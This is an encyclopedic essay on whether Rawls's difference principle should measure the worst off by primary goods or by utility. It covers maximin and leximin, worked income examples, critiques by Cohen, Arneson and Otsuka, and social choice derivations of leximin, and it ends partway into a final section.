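# Primary Goods or Utility: What Rawls's Difference Principle Maximises for the Worst Off

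## The difference principle, maximin and utility

The difference principle is a principle of distributive justice which holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) proposed it in 1971 as part of a larger theory he called justice as fairness. On his view, a surgeon may earn more than a cleaner only if the arrangements that allow this leave the least advantaged better off than any other workable arrangements would.

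Applying the difference principle requires a measure of advantage, to determine who is least advantaged and what counts as a benefit to them. Rawls measured advantage by people's shares of certain goods, such as income. Economists more often measure it by utility, a number for how satisfied people are or how well their preferences are met. The principle can require quite different divisions of the same total income under the two measures.

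### The two principles and their order

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets out two principles of justice, and the difference principle is part of the second. The first, the principle of equal liberty, gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have too, including the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second governs social and economic inequalities and combines the difference principle with fair equality of opportunity. Fair equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to all and that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they start in.

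Rawls reworded his two principles of justice over the years. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, compares three versions. After criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Rawls replaced the "most extensive" system of liberties with a "fully adequate scheme", but he hardly changed the difference principle.

Liberty comes before fair opportunity, and fair opportunity before the difference principle. A government may not take the vote from a group of citizens in order to make them richer, even if they would accept the bargain. So the difference principle only ranks arrangements that have passed the other two tests, at least where conditions are favourable enough for the basic liberties to be established.

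The difference principle ranks versions of the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken as one system. Rawls starts with these institutions because they shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone can be said to deserve anything. He does not offer his principles as rules for clubs or private associations, or for distributing supplies to known individuals in need. "Persons" in the principles refers to representative holders of social positions, such as the typical unskilled worker.

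Rawls argues for the principles with a thought experiment, the original position. In it, parties must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their own idea of a good life. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. The veil removes the information each would need to favour himself. Rawls argues that the parties would choose his two principles over the principle of maximising utility.

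### Maximin and leximin

Suppose a society can choose among three economic arrangements, and a single number measures how well each class does. Under the first, entrepreneurs and unskilled workers both get 10. Under the second, higher rewards lead entrepreneurs to invest and innovate, so entrepreneurs get 30 and workers get 16. Under the third, entrepreneurs' rewards are higher still, but part of the increase is taken from the workers, so entrepreneurs get 50 and workers get 14. The difference principle selects the second arrangement because it gives the workers more than either the equal arrangement or the one with the largest total.

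Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, write this rule as max{min{x₁, x₂}}, where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the more and the less favoured group. One takes the smaller number in each pair, then picks the pair whose smaller number is largest. This is maximin, which ranks options by the position of whoever is worst off in each.

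The name "maximin" comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, where the minimum is the worst thing that could happen to a single chooser. In Rawls's example, there are three possible decisions, and the result of each depends on which of three circumstances holds. In hundreds of dollars, the first decision yields −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. The maximin rule is to choose the third, because its worst result is a gain of 500 dollars, while the others risk a loss. Rawls used this rule to help explain the choice in the original position, but in the book he avoided calling the difference principle "maximin" because he thought the shared name would suggest that his case depends on extreme fear of risk. Shenoy and Martin, however, cite papers from 1974 in which he used the word for the difference principle himself.

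Maximin cannot break ties at the bottom. If three people can have either 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 7 and 8, the worst off gets 3 either way. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst off, and then the third if necessary, so it ranks 3, 7 and 8 higher. Rawls states a version of this as the "lexical difference principle", then sets it aside because he expects real institutions to produce such ties rarely.

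Rawls raises a harder objection to his own principle. Whether the better placed may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. He replies that no real society faces that choice, because under equal liberties and fair opportunity more people acquire valuable skills and competition narrows the gaps. That is a claim about how economies behave, and anyone who doubts it will find maximin much less attractive.

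### Primary goods and the least advantaged

The numbers above measured something unspecified. For Rawls they measure primary goods, which are the things citizens need whatever their particular aims in life. Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, lists them under five headings:

1. the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience;
2. freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities;
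3. the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility;
4. income and wealth;
5. the social bases of self-respect, meaning those features of institutions that people normally need in order to have a sense of their own worth.

Health and intelligence are not on the list. Rawls calls them natural goods, because institutions influence them but do not directly distribute them.

The prior principles guarantee everyone the same liberties and fair opportunities, so citizens can differ only in the goods under the last three headings. Identifying who has least overall requires an index, a rule that combines the amounts of these goods into one ranking, which raises the question of how to weight them. In the 1982 essay, Rawls mostly avoids that question by using what he calls the "simplest form" of the difference principle, which counts only income and wealth. Gilabert divides the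 list a little differently, assigning offices to fair equality of opportunity and only income and wealth to the difference principle.

The least advantaged are the people with the lowest index over a complete life. A medical student living on a loan has very little income this year, but her lifetime prospects are good, so she does not belong to the group. Rawls defines the group as those who start in it and stay in it, so a chance of leaving it does not count as improving anyone's prospects. For practical purposes, he suggests two rough ways to identify the group: count everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or count everyone below half the median. He admits that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

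### Utility and comparisons between people

Utility can be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal utility represents only how a person ranks the options. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A cardinal utility is measurable in the sense that the gaps between the numbers also have meaning. It could show that moving from water to coffee improves this person's situation twice as much as moving from coffee to tea.

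Neither kind alone is enough to determine whether the tea drinker is better off than her neighbour. That takes an interpersonal comparison, which can be of levels (who is worse off?) or of gains and losses (does she gain more than he loses?). Maximin requires only comparisons of levels, while utilitarians, who add up utilities, must compare gains and losses on a common scale.

Suppose two people have utilities of 1 and 9 under one policy, and 4 and 5 under another. The first policy has the larger sum, 10 against 9, but maximin favours the second because its minimum is higher, 4 against 1. If the numbers show only the order of the levels, we may just as well replace each with its square root. The sums become 4 and about 4.24, so utilitarianism now favours the second policy. Maximin still favours it, since the minimums become 1 and 2. Rawls calls comparisons of this kind "co-ordinal", meaning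 that they do not change under any increasing transformation, provided that everyone's numbers undergo the same one.

Under the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, one option is better than another if everyone prefers it. Applying the principle does not require comparing people. If two people can have 5 units each or 4 units each, and both want more, then 5 each is better. In a related sense, an arrangement is Pareto efficient when no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. With 10 units to share, 5 each is efficient, but so is 10 for one person and nothing for the other. Justice must require more than efficiency because, as Rawls points out, even serfdom could be efficient if no reform could free the serfs without some loss to the landowners.

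Welfarism is the view that we should judge states of affairs only by the utilities people have in them. Suppose the inhabitants of two countries have the same utilities, person for person, but one country bans a minority religion whose followers have learned to be content without it. A welfarist must call the two equally good, but Rawls need not, because he holds that equal liberty of conscience is a requirement of justice in its own right. Utilitarianism in its usual form is welfarist, and so is utility maximin, which applies the maximin rule to utilities. Index maximin is not welfarist, because it applies the rule to the index of primary goods.

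Rawls proposed index maximin. In a footnote to the 1982 essay, he calls the utility version "a serious misunderstanding from a philosophical standpoint". He adds that the mistake need not affect applications in economics and social choice theory, so long as the index of primary goods has the formal properties those applications require.

### One sum of income, two divisions

Suppose there are 132 units of income to divide among three people. Bo gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of income. Ann, who is ill, gets 0.5, and Cy, who has expensive tastes, gets 0.4. Cy is based on Rawls's example of a person who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes, whom Rawls contrasts with one satisfied with milk, bread and beans. Assume also that everyone's utility can be measured on a common scale.

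Income is the only primary good here, so index maximin makes the smallest income as large as possible. That means 132 ÷ 3, or 44 each.

Utility maximin makes the smallest utility as large as possible. As long as one person has less utility than the others, shifting income towards that person raises the minimum, so the minimum is largest when all three utilities are equal. If the common level is u, Bo needs u units of income to reach it, Ann needs 2u and Cy needs 2.5u. Together they need 5.5u, which must equal 132, so u is 24.

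| | Utility per unit of income | Income under index maximin | Utility under index maximin | Income under utility maximin | Utility under utility maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | 1 | 44 | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| Ann (ill) | 0.5 | 44 | 22 | 48 | 24 |
| Cy (expensive tastes) | 0.4 | 44 | 17.6 | 60 | 24 |

Linear utilities keep the arithmetic simple, though real people presumably get less from each extra unit as their income rises. Fixing the total is also a simplification. If a higher reward for Bo raised output to 156, with 60 for Bo and 48 each for Ann and Cy, index maximin would rank that above 44 each. Rawls's principles do not cover allotments to named individuals, so Bo, Ann and Cy are best understood as large groups under rival tax systems.

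The two rules differ on who is worst off because one measures income and the other utility. When each person has an income of 44, Cy has the lowest utility, followed by Ann. When Bo has 24, Ann 48 and Cy 60, all three have the same utility, but Bo has the lowest income. Each rule's solution is therefore unjust by the other's standard. The Pareto principle cannot decide between them, because Bo prefers equal incomes while Ann and Cy prefer the unequal division.

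When utility replaces income as the measure, Bo gives up 20 units, of which Ann receives 4 and Cy receives 16. I think most people would expect Ann to have the stronger claim because she is sick, yet more goes to Cy, who has a taste for good wine.

Utility maximin cannot distinguish the two claims, because the only facts it uses about Ann and Cy are the figures 0.5 and 0.4. If instead Cy were ill and Ann had expensive tastes, the figures and the division would stay the same. A defender of the rule could try to exclude some sources of low utility, such as tastes that people chose to cultivate, but then the division would depend on something other than utility.

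Index maximin also treats Ann and Cy alike, giving neither anything extra. Rawls intends this result for Cy, because he holds citizens responsible for their own tastes. He sets Ann's case aside, assuming for the time being that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range. He concedes that the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned if no solution could be found even for ordinary medical needs within that range.

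## Why Rawls measures advantage by primary goods

The case for maximin leaves open what the rule should measure. Parties in the original position who worry about ending up at the bottom have a reason to raise the minimum, but that minimum could be the smallest income or the smallest utility. Venezia, in *Bienes sociales primarios versus utilidad*, concludes that Rawls needs separate arguments for primary goods. Rawls gives most of them in his 1982 essay, which starts from the fact that citizens of a free society disagree about how to live.

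### Citizens who disagree about the good

A conception of the good is a person's view of what is worth having and doing in life. Plato, Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas thought all fully rational people would share the same one. Rawls sides with Locke, Kant and Mill, who, as he reads them, accepted that rational people can hold many conflicting conceptions. He also thinks some of these are incommensurable, meaning they have too little in common for anyone to rank lives based on them on a single scale.

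Rawls imagines a society with two groups. Members of one love contemplating nature, value gentleness and try to take good care of the natural world. Members of the other prize self-discipline and enjoy the risks of adventure and competition. Each group regards the other's way of life with distaste. Members can judge which group lives better only by their own group's standards, so their answers will conflict. But everyone can agree about who has the higher income and who may vote.

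Rawls argues that satisfaction is itself a conception of the good, against a utilitarian who could propose it as the common standard because it favours neither contemplation nor adventure. In a passage from *Political Liberalism* (1993) quoted by Venezia, he compares a state that maximises the satisfaction of preferences to one that promotes Catholicism or Protestantism, because each would act on a view of life's purpose that citizens do not generally share. He also thinks that only people without firm commitments could accept a public ranking of everyone's overall satisfaction, since accepting it would mean being ready to give up any loyalty for a higher place in the ranking.

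In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson argues that the premise of incommensurability undermines the case for primary goods. If nobody can compare lives, then nobody can say that a sick, destitute and illiterate person probably lives worse than someone healthy, wealthy and well educated, and it is unclear why the wealthy person should pay taxes to help the destitute one. Resources matter because of what people can achieve with them, so someone who refuses to compare achievements has no obvious reason to care who holds the resources.

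Rawls can answer that he never ruled out every comparison. He assumes a "partial similarity" among conceptions of the good. The nature lovers and the adventurers want different lives, but both need liberties and money to lead them. This is enough to explain why the destitute person has a complaint. But it also weakens the case against other measures, because people who agree that everyone needs an income may also agree that severe pain makes anyone worse off. Disagreement about the good is therefore a reason to reject a complete public ranking of lives, but not every measure that includes more than resources.

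### A standard that anyone can check

We can find out whether a society guarantees freedom of conscience by looking at its laws and at how officials apply them. Income and wealth are harder to measure, but once people agree on a method, anyone can in principle check who has more. Nobody has to investigate how citizens feel. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, takes the same approach even to self-respect. He counts only its social bases as a primary good, not the attitude itself. These bases include the fact that citizens have equal basic rights and publicly recognise this.

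Rawls wants people to be able to check whether institutions are just because his principles are meant for what he calls a well-ordered society. In such a society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that the others accept them too, and has good reason to believe that the main institutions satisfy them. Its citizens can settle a claim only if they agree on what counts as a benefit.

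Rawls's case for primary goods does not depend on the difficulty of comparing people's well-being. As Arneson points out, Rawls allowed in *A Theory of Justice* that this problem might be solvable, and said that the real difficulties with utilitarianism lay elsewhere. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not settle the matter for him, because citizens would still disagree about whether institutions should promote it.

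The political philosopher G. A. Cohen doubts that what justice is about depends on what can be checked. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), he imagines an official from a "Ministry of Equality" who asks people, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" He accepts that such questioning could be intolerably intrusive, but he thinks this is a reason for the state to hold back from equalising welfare, and that welfare might still be what people should ideally have in equal amounts.

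Cohen and Rawls are partly answering different questions. Cohen asks what people should have equal amounts of, setting aside the drawbacks of making them equal. Rawls wants a standard that citizens can use together to judge their institutions, so he would have no use for a measure they could not apply in public, even if it accurately tracked how well people's lives were going.

### What citizens need

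In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls introduced primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants. That made the list look like an empirical claim about human psychology. Rawls later admitted that the book was ambiguous on this point, and in the 1982 essay he derived the goods from a conception of the citizen. He ascribed two "highest-order interests" to citizens. The first is in developing and using a sense of justice, which is the capacity to honour fair terms of cooperation. The second is in developing and using the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good.

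Suppose a woman who grew up in a strict religious community begins to doubt its teachings. Freedom of thought lets her examine them, and free choice of occupation and her own income let her leave if she chooses. If she stays, she needs freedom of conscience to practise her faith. Rawls explains the remaining goods similarly. Positions of responsibility let people use their capacities for self-government, and the social bases of self-respect help them pursue their aims with confidence. He also uses the two interests to explain why the basic liberties come before income.

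Primary goods are therefore needs of a particular kind, and a need can give someone a stronger claim on other people than an equally intense desire. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes two kinds of standard for judging how urgent people's claims are. A subjective standard depends solely on the preferences of those affected, and an objective standard does not. Someone might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By a subjective standard, his claim to help with the monument is at least as urgent as his claim to food. Most of us would disagree. Scanlon infers from such judgements that we seem to use objective standards, although he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

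Rawls borrows one of Scanlon's suggestions for an objective standard, which is that people whose preferences diverge can construct one for use in moral argument. It has authority because it is the best standard they can all accept. Rawls says the index of primary goods comes close to this description, although he would not want to call the use of primary goods a convention.

### The charge of individualism

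The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are more useful to people who can pursue their aims individually than to people whose good depends on particular relationships or a shared way of life. Money and free choice of occupation help a collector of paintings a good deal, but they do less for someone who wants to live in a village where everyone farms the land together and keeps the same faith, because she cannot buy neighbours who share her convictions. Adina Schwartz, another early critic, raised a similar worry about a socialist who could not accept a society built on a preference for more wealth over less.

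This threatens the original position as well as the list of primary goods. Kis points out in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the parties know only that they all prefer having primary goods to lacking them, and having more to less. If some citizens would reject that preference once the veil was lifted, the parties have not represented them fairly.

In his 2001 book, Rawls refuses to draw up the list by surveying the religions and philosophies that people actually hold, working out what the followers of each need, and taking a kind of average, a method that might have satisfied Nagel. He claims that primary goods are fair to free and equal citizens, who can use them to pursue any conception of the good compatible with justice, not that they strike a fair balance between conceptions of the good.

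So Rawls can concede that the villager's way of life will be harder to sustain than the collector's. She has no complaint of injustice as long as she has her fair share of goods and is free to join with like-minded people, with whom she may pool her income. This reply works only for people who accept Rawls's picture of the citizen. A believer who regards her faith as beyond revision may see little value in the power to revise it. Rawls asks her to accept institutions that protect other people's freedom to leave her faith, though he does not ask her to doubt it herself.

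### Expensive tastes and responsibility for ends

Rawls proposes a social division of responsibility. Citizens as a collective body must maintain the basic liberties and fair opportunities and provide everyone with a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations must then adjust their aims to the share they can expect. A strong desire therefore does not give anyone a claim on resources, just as the strength of a conviction does not show that it is true. Rawls compares this with religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people oppose one another's faiths.

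This is why Cy gets no extra income for his taste in wine. Rawls argues that we could think this unfair to Cy only if we regarded his tastes as cravings that simply happened to him. But people have some part in forming their preferences. Those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

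Cohen accepts this as an objection to equal welfare but denies that it supports primary goods. He argues that if people are responsible for some of their tastes, society should compensate them only for the others. The result is equality of opportunity for welfare, a principle Arneson developed. Cohen's own view is a little broader, since he would also correct for disadvantages that do not reduce welfare. He points out that some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable in winter as others are without them. These people did not choose to feel the cold, but an index of income treats them the same as the wine lover.

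Cohen also finds a tension within Rawls's theory. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls declines to reward people for conscientious effort, because natural ability and circumstances influence how hard they try and this influence can't be separated out. Yet he makes people bear the full cost of their tastes, even though they are only partly responsible for those as well.

Rawls could reply that adults can reasonably expect one another to live within a fair share, and that he can say this without judging whether Cy, or anyone else, deserves to be unhappy. According to Cohen, Rawls moved in this direction in an unpublished 1986 paper, where he put less emphasis on people's control over their tastes and more on whether it is appropriate to hold them accountable.

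Arneson argues that people choose their plans but not their values. A poor peasant may sensibly plan to do no more than keep her family alive, but Arneson sees no reason why her poverty should change her view of the value of great art and music. She forms that view by weighing reasons, and she cannot choose which reasons will persuade her. Some people reason poorly or absorb the values around them too readily, and through no fault of their own they end up with aims that ruin their lives. A society that follows Rawls would treat this as none of its business, which Arneson calls "individualism with a vengeance".

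The philosopher Norman Daniels defends Rawls on this point, arguing that if people seriously fail to choose their aims rationally, society should provide medical care to restore their capacity for choice. Arneson answers that other kinds of help may do more for these people than treatment would. He adds that many people are rational enough to need no treatment but still form bad aims for reasons they could not control.

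Arneson is surely right that people cannot change their values at will, but Rawls's division of responsibility does not require them to. Cy can go on believing that fine wine is one of the best things in life and still stop expecting his neighbours to pay for it. The people who feel the cold are a harder case for Rawls, because no change in their aims would warm them. Their situation is closer to illness, which Rawls sets aside.

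According to Cohen, Scanlon thinks that society may ignore expensive tastes because they are peripheral or idiosyncratic, and that whether people chose them is only superficially significant. If Scanlon is right, the wine lover differs from the person who feels the cold because warmth is an ordinary human need and wine is not. Cohen still thinks that choice matters, but he amended his proposal to take account of Scanlon's argument.

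### Pleasure in other people's subjection

Suppose a man is so miserable about living near people of another religion that he is the least satisfied person in the country. Under utility maximin, relieving his misery would come first, even if that meant driving his neighbours out. Rawls raised this kind of objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice*, arguing that utilitarians must count the pleasure people take in discriminating against others unless disregarding it produces more satisfaction overall. In the 1982 essay, Rawls says that institutions should not help people oppress others as an end in itself. An index of primary goods does not include the man's misery, so nobody has to weigh it against his neighbours' freedom.

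Defenders of a utility measure can avoid this result by leaving some preferences out. Cohen suggests counting only "inoffensive" welfare. Venezia proposes excluding all external preferences (preferences about what other people should have) and counting only what people want for themselves after calm and informed reflection. He concludes that, with such changes, a utility standard can meet Rawls's objections about discrimination, pluralism and expensive tastes.

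Excluding preferences about other people removes the hostile neighbour's preference, but it also removes a mother's wish that her children do well, which few people would want to ignore. It also fails to remove offensive preferences about a person's own situation, such as wanting servants who dare not refuse an order. To pick out exactly the offensive preferences, a utilitarian needs some prior idea of what people owe one another, and so can no longer judge institutions by utilities alone.

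That does not rule out the filtered measure, since someone can reject welfarism and still use filtered utility to identify the worst off. But the filtered measure is much harder to apply in public, so each change that answers one of Rawls's moral objections strengthens his practical objection. Officials would have to find out how satisfied people are, which of their preferences concern others, and, if they also adopt equality of opportunity for welfare, which tastes people are responsible for.

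### A measure for the basic structure

Rawls offers primary goods only as a measure for judging the basic structure. Whether they suit other comparisons is, he writes, "another matter entirely". We often use other measures in everyday life. We choose a friend's birthday present by what the friend would like, a doctor asks what patients need to recover, and a teacher deciding whom to encourage may consider how hard each student has tried. It would be a mistake for a parent to judge how well her children are doing by their pocket money, and nothing in Rawls's argument implies that she should.

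In the 2001 book, Rawls contrasts distributive justice with allocation. In allocation, someone divides a given stock of things among particular people whose needs and preferences she knows, and who did nothing to produce it. An aid worker handing out blankets, for example, should ask who is cold. A legislature writing tax law, by contrast, sets rules under which millions of people will produce things, make agreements and plan their lives over decades.

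Such rules need regular correction. Even if every agreement between individuals is fair, the results can accumulate until a few people hold most of the wealth and others no longer have fair opportunities. Rawls compares the remedy to the draft in professional basketball, which keeps the league evenly matched by letting the weakest teams choose first among new players. Inheritance laws can do something similar without anyone supervising particular transactions. A rough measure of advantage that everyone understands may serve this purpose better than a precise one that few can apply.

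Rawls also focuses on the basic structure because it influences what people want. People base their ambitions on the opportunities they can realistically expect, and social conditions determine which of their abilities they develop. Someone may be satisfied with very little because her society taught her to expect no more, so her satisfaction would be poor evidence that its institutions are just.

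This restriction protects Rawls from many counterexamples. It also means that anyone who wants to use primary goods in another setting needs a new argument. Some of his reasons, such as the need for a public standard, may still apply, but a small group of friends who know one another well may not need such a standard.

### Reciprocity and equal division

Rawls's later defence of the difference principle also relies on primary goods. In the 2001 book, he denies that the principle depends on a strong aversion to uncertainty, which he says would be a very weak argument. He appeals instead to reciprocity, the idea that everyone who does their part in social cooperation should benefit compared with a suitable starting point. He takes that starting point to be an equal division of primary goods.

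In the earlier example, entrepreneurs and workers get 10 each, 30 and 16, or 50 and 14. Moving from 10 each to 30 and 16 benefits both groups, but moving on to 50 and 14 would benefit the entrepreneurs and make the workers worse off. Rawls thinks that the entrepreneurs should agree to stop at 30 and 16, and that by agreeing publicly they assure the workers that they will not seek gains that make the workers worse off.

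Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this result depends on the order in which Rawls considers the arrangements. Giving entrepreneurs 50 and workers 14 is also better for everyone than giving each 10. If we had started with that comparison, then moving to 30 and 16 would have benefited the workers at the entrepreneurs' expense. In Rawls's diagram, the equal division results from very high taxes on higher earners, and taxes fall as one moves along the curve. Otsuka sees no reason why a society must consider high tax rates before low ones.

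Otsuka acknowledges that the arrangement with 30 and 16 has one distinctive advantage. If a fourth arrangement gave entrepreneurs 20 and workers 15, both groups would gain by moving from it to 30 and 16, whereas workers would lose 1 unit by moving to 50 and 14. But the fourth arrangement is already unequal, so it is unclear why reciprocity should require a comparison with it.

Otsuka argues that a natural response to the problem leads to a rival principle, restricted utility, which maximises average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Restricted utility favours 50 and 14 if the two groups are the same size, utility is proportional to the goods they hold, and 14 meets the minimum.

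The argument also assumes that the same people are worst off under every arrangement. Suppose one arrangement gives miners 16 and engineers 30, while a second gives miners 50 and engineers 14. The difference principle favours the first because its lowest share is larger. The miners could complain that they would have had 50 under the second, but Rawls disregards this complaint because he compares the lowest positions, whoever occupies them. Otsuka thinks it matters morally whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been, and he defends the difference principle on that more personal basis.

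None of this settles what to divide equally at the start. Bo, Ann and Cy would have unequal utilities if their incomes were equal, so we cannot equalise both. Rawls has a reason to begin with goods, because he regards citizens as cooperating to produce the resources on which they make claims. A utilitarian can accept that citizens cooperate in this way and still think that the resources matter only for the satisfaction they bring.

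## How social choice theory restated the principle in utilities

Economists had a practical reason to side with the utilitarian. Social choice theory studies how to rank options for a society using facts about its members, and its models already described each option by the utilities it gave people. Within a few years of *A Theory of Justice*, social choice theorists had rewritten the difference principle as a rule about utilities and proved theorems about it.

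### Arrow's reading of Rawls

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, wrote Rawls's rule as maximise min uᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility of the i-th member of society. Arrow knew that Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, which he discussed a few pages later, but he saw them as a way around the problem of comparing different people's satisfaction. Economists often avoid that problem by assuming that everyone has the same utility function, and Arrow thought Rawls ended up doing something similar.

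Rawls's wording encouraged this reading. Shenoy and Martin, following a passage in the 1971 book, state the lexical difference principle in terms of the "welfare" of representative persons. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes another passage, where Rawls says it is enough that "the least favored person can be identified and his rational preference determined". Economists call a number that represents someone's preferences a utility.

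The change from primary goods to utilities affects which objections apply. Arrow objected that maximin would require medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if the expense reduced everyone else to poverty. This is a serious objection to utility maximin, since these patients may well have the lowest utility. Index maximin does not require the procedures, because a patient with an average income is not among the least advantaged. But Rawls avoids the objection only because his index leaves out illness, which is itself a problem.

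### Why economists wanted to compare levels

Social choice theorists had been looking for a way around a theorem that Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into one social ranking. Arrow required such a rule to work whatever rankings people have (unrestricted domain), to put one option above another if everyone prefers it, and to rank any two options based only on how people rank those two (independence). He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet these requirements.

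In a 1970 book, the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds for cardinal utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, if we cannot compare them between people. Suppose Bo's utility is 10 under one policy and 1 under another. Without a common scale, we may rescale and shift his numbers separately from everyone else's, so that 10 and 1 become 1.1 and 1. The only fact about these two policies that every such change preserves is that Bo prefers the first.

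Sen proposed a framework that starts from utilities instead of people's rankings of the options. It gives each person i a utility U(x, i) under each option x, and a rule then converts any possible set of utility functions into a social ranking. The theorist must specify whether we can compare people's utility levels, their gains and losses, or both. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* that allowing comparisons between people is the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem.

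Independence and unrestricted domain now apply to utilities. Theorists usually add the strong Pareto principle, under which an option is better if it gives someone more utility and nobody less, and two options are equally good if everyone has the same utility in both. Together, these assumptions imply welfarism.

D'Aspremont takes an example from Sen. A rich person and a poor person have utilities of 10 and 4 without a redistributive tax, and 8 and 7 with it. In a second case, a cheerful motorcyclist and a miserable pedestrian have utilities of 10 and 4 if the motorcyclist rides past, and 8 and 7 if he falls into a ditch, which delights the pedestrian. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and thinks the tax is an improvement must also think the accident is one.

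An imagined third case, which includes all four options with the same utilities as before, shows why. Unrestricted domain ensures that the rule covers this case. The tax and the accident are equally good because they give everyone the same utilities, and no tax and no accident are equally good for the same reason. Since the tax is better than no tax, the accident must be better than no accident. Independence extends this ranking to the original accident case, because the utilities there are the same.

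After this step, primary goods such as liberties and incomes can affect the ranking only by affecting utility. Blackorby and Bossert defend this by citing the political theorist Robert Goodin's suggestion that a social improvement should be better for at least one person, since otherwise we risk making empty gestures. Rawls cannot accept that standard, since he would protect the basic liberties even if doing so raised nobody's utility.

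### The leximin theorem

Once only utilities matter, we can treat each option as a list of people's utilities. Two more axioms then lead to leximin. Under anonymity, it does not matter who has which utility, so two lists with the same numbers in a different order are equally good. The second axiom, the economist Peter Hammond's equity axiom, applies to lists that differ for only two people. If moving from one list to the other gives the worse off of these two more and the better off less, without reversing their ranking, the new list is at least as good as the old one.

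The leximin theorem states that, given unrestricted domain and independence, leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond's equity axiom. According to Rawls's 1982 essay, Hammond and Steven Strasnick each proved a version of the theorem in 1974 and published it in 1976. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published another derivation in 1977, and Arrow published his own the same year.

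D'Aspremont's proof for two people is short. Let u and v be two lists. By anonymity, we can write the lower utility first in each, so that u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂). If u₁ and v₁ are equal, strong Pareto favours the list with the higher second number, as leximin requires. Now suppose that u₁ is greater than v₁. If u₂ is at least as large as v₂, strong Pareto favours u. In the remaining case, v has the lower minimum but the higher maximum:

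v₁ < u₁ ≤ u₂ < v₂

Let w = (w₁, w₂) be a third list such that v₁ < w₁ < w₂ < u₁. Both people have more in u than in w, so u is better than w by strong Pareto. The numbers in w lie between those in v, so w is at least as good as v by the equity axiom. Therefore u, the list with the higher minimum, is better than v, however much the better-off person loses.

For example, let u be (2, 3), v be (1, 10) and w be (1.2, 1.5). Both people are worse off in w than in u, but the equity axiom makes w at least as good as v.

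In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) uses the same numbers to criticise leximin, which ranks (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1). Moving to (3, 2) gives the worse-off person 1 more unit in both cases, but the better-off person loses 7 units in the first and only 1 in the second. Leximin treats these losses alike. If only levels are comparable, any other rule must do so too, because we may relabel 10 as 4 while leaving 1, 2 and 3 unchanged, and the two comparisons then contain the same information.

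Leximin also ignores how many people lose. Sen considers a rule, leximin-2, that applies leximin only when two people are affected and everyone else is indifferent. He reports that, given unrestricted domain and independence, this rule implies leximin for any number of people.

For example, three people might have utilities of 1, 10 and 10. Under leximin-2, it is better to change the first two utilities to 1.5 and 3, which gives (1.5, 3, 10). It is then better to change the first and third to 2 and 3, which gives (2, 3, 3). Overall, the first person has gained 1 and the other two have lost 7 each. We could take 7 units from each of a million people by dividing the same gain into smaller steps.

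Hammond's axiom already gives strong priority to the worse off, so it is not very surprising that it leads to leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers's version relies more on which utility comparisons are possible. It keeps strong Pareto and anonymity and adds separability, which means that anyone whose utility is the same in both options does not affect the ranking. If only utility levels are comparable, these axioms leave just leximin and leximax, which favours the best-off person. To exclude leximax, it is enough to assume that in at least one case of the kind Hammond describes, the more equal list of utilities is at least as good.

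If we can compare people's gains and losses in utility but not their levels, the same axioms lead to utilitarianism. D'Aspremont finds it disturbing that the difference between the two theories can depend entirely on which comparisons we allow. A utilitarian and a defender of leximin could agree on every other axiom and disagree only about what information on other people's utility we can have or are willing to use.

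### The one shared preference

Several people noticed that these theorems were not about Rawls's own measure. In his 1979 lecture, Sen said the rule of judging a state by its lowest utility was often attributed to Rawls, then added, "Except by John Rawls!" Yet he still called the theorems derivations of the difference principle. D'Aspremont also defined the difference principle in terms of utilities, while acknowledging that Rawls's theory seemed opposed to welfarism. He concluded that social choice theory needed axioms for models that were not welfarist.

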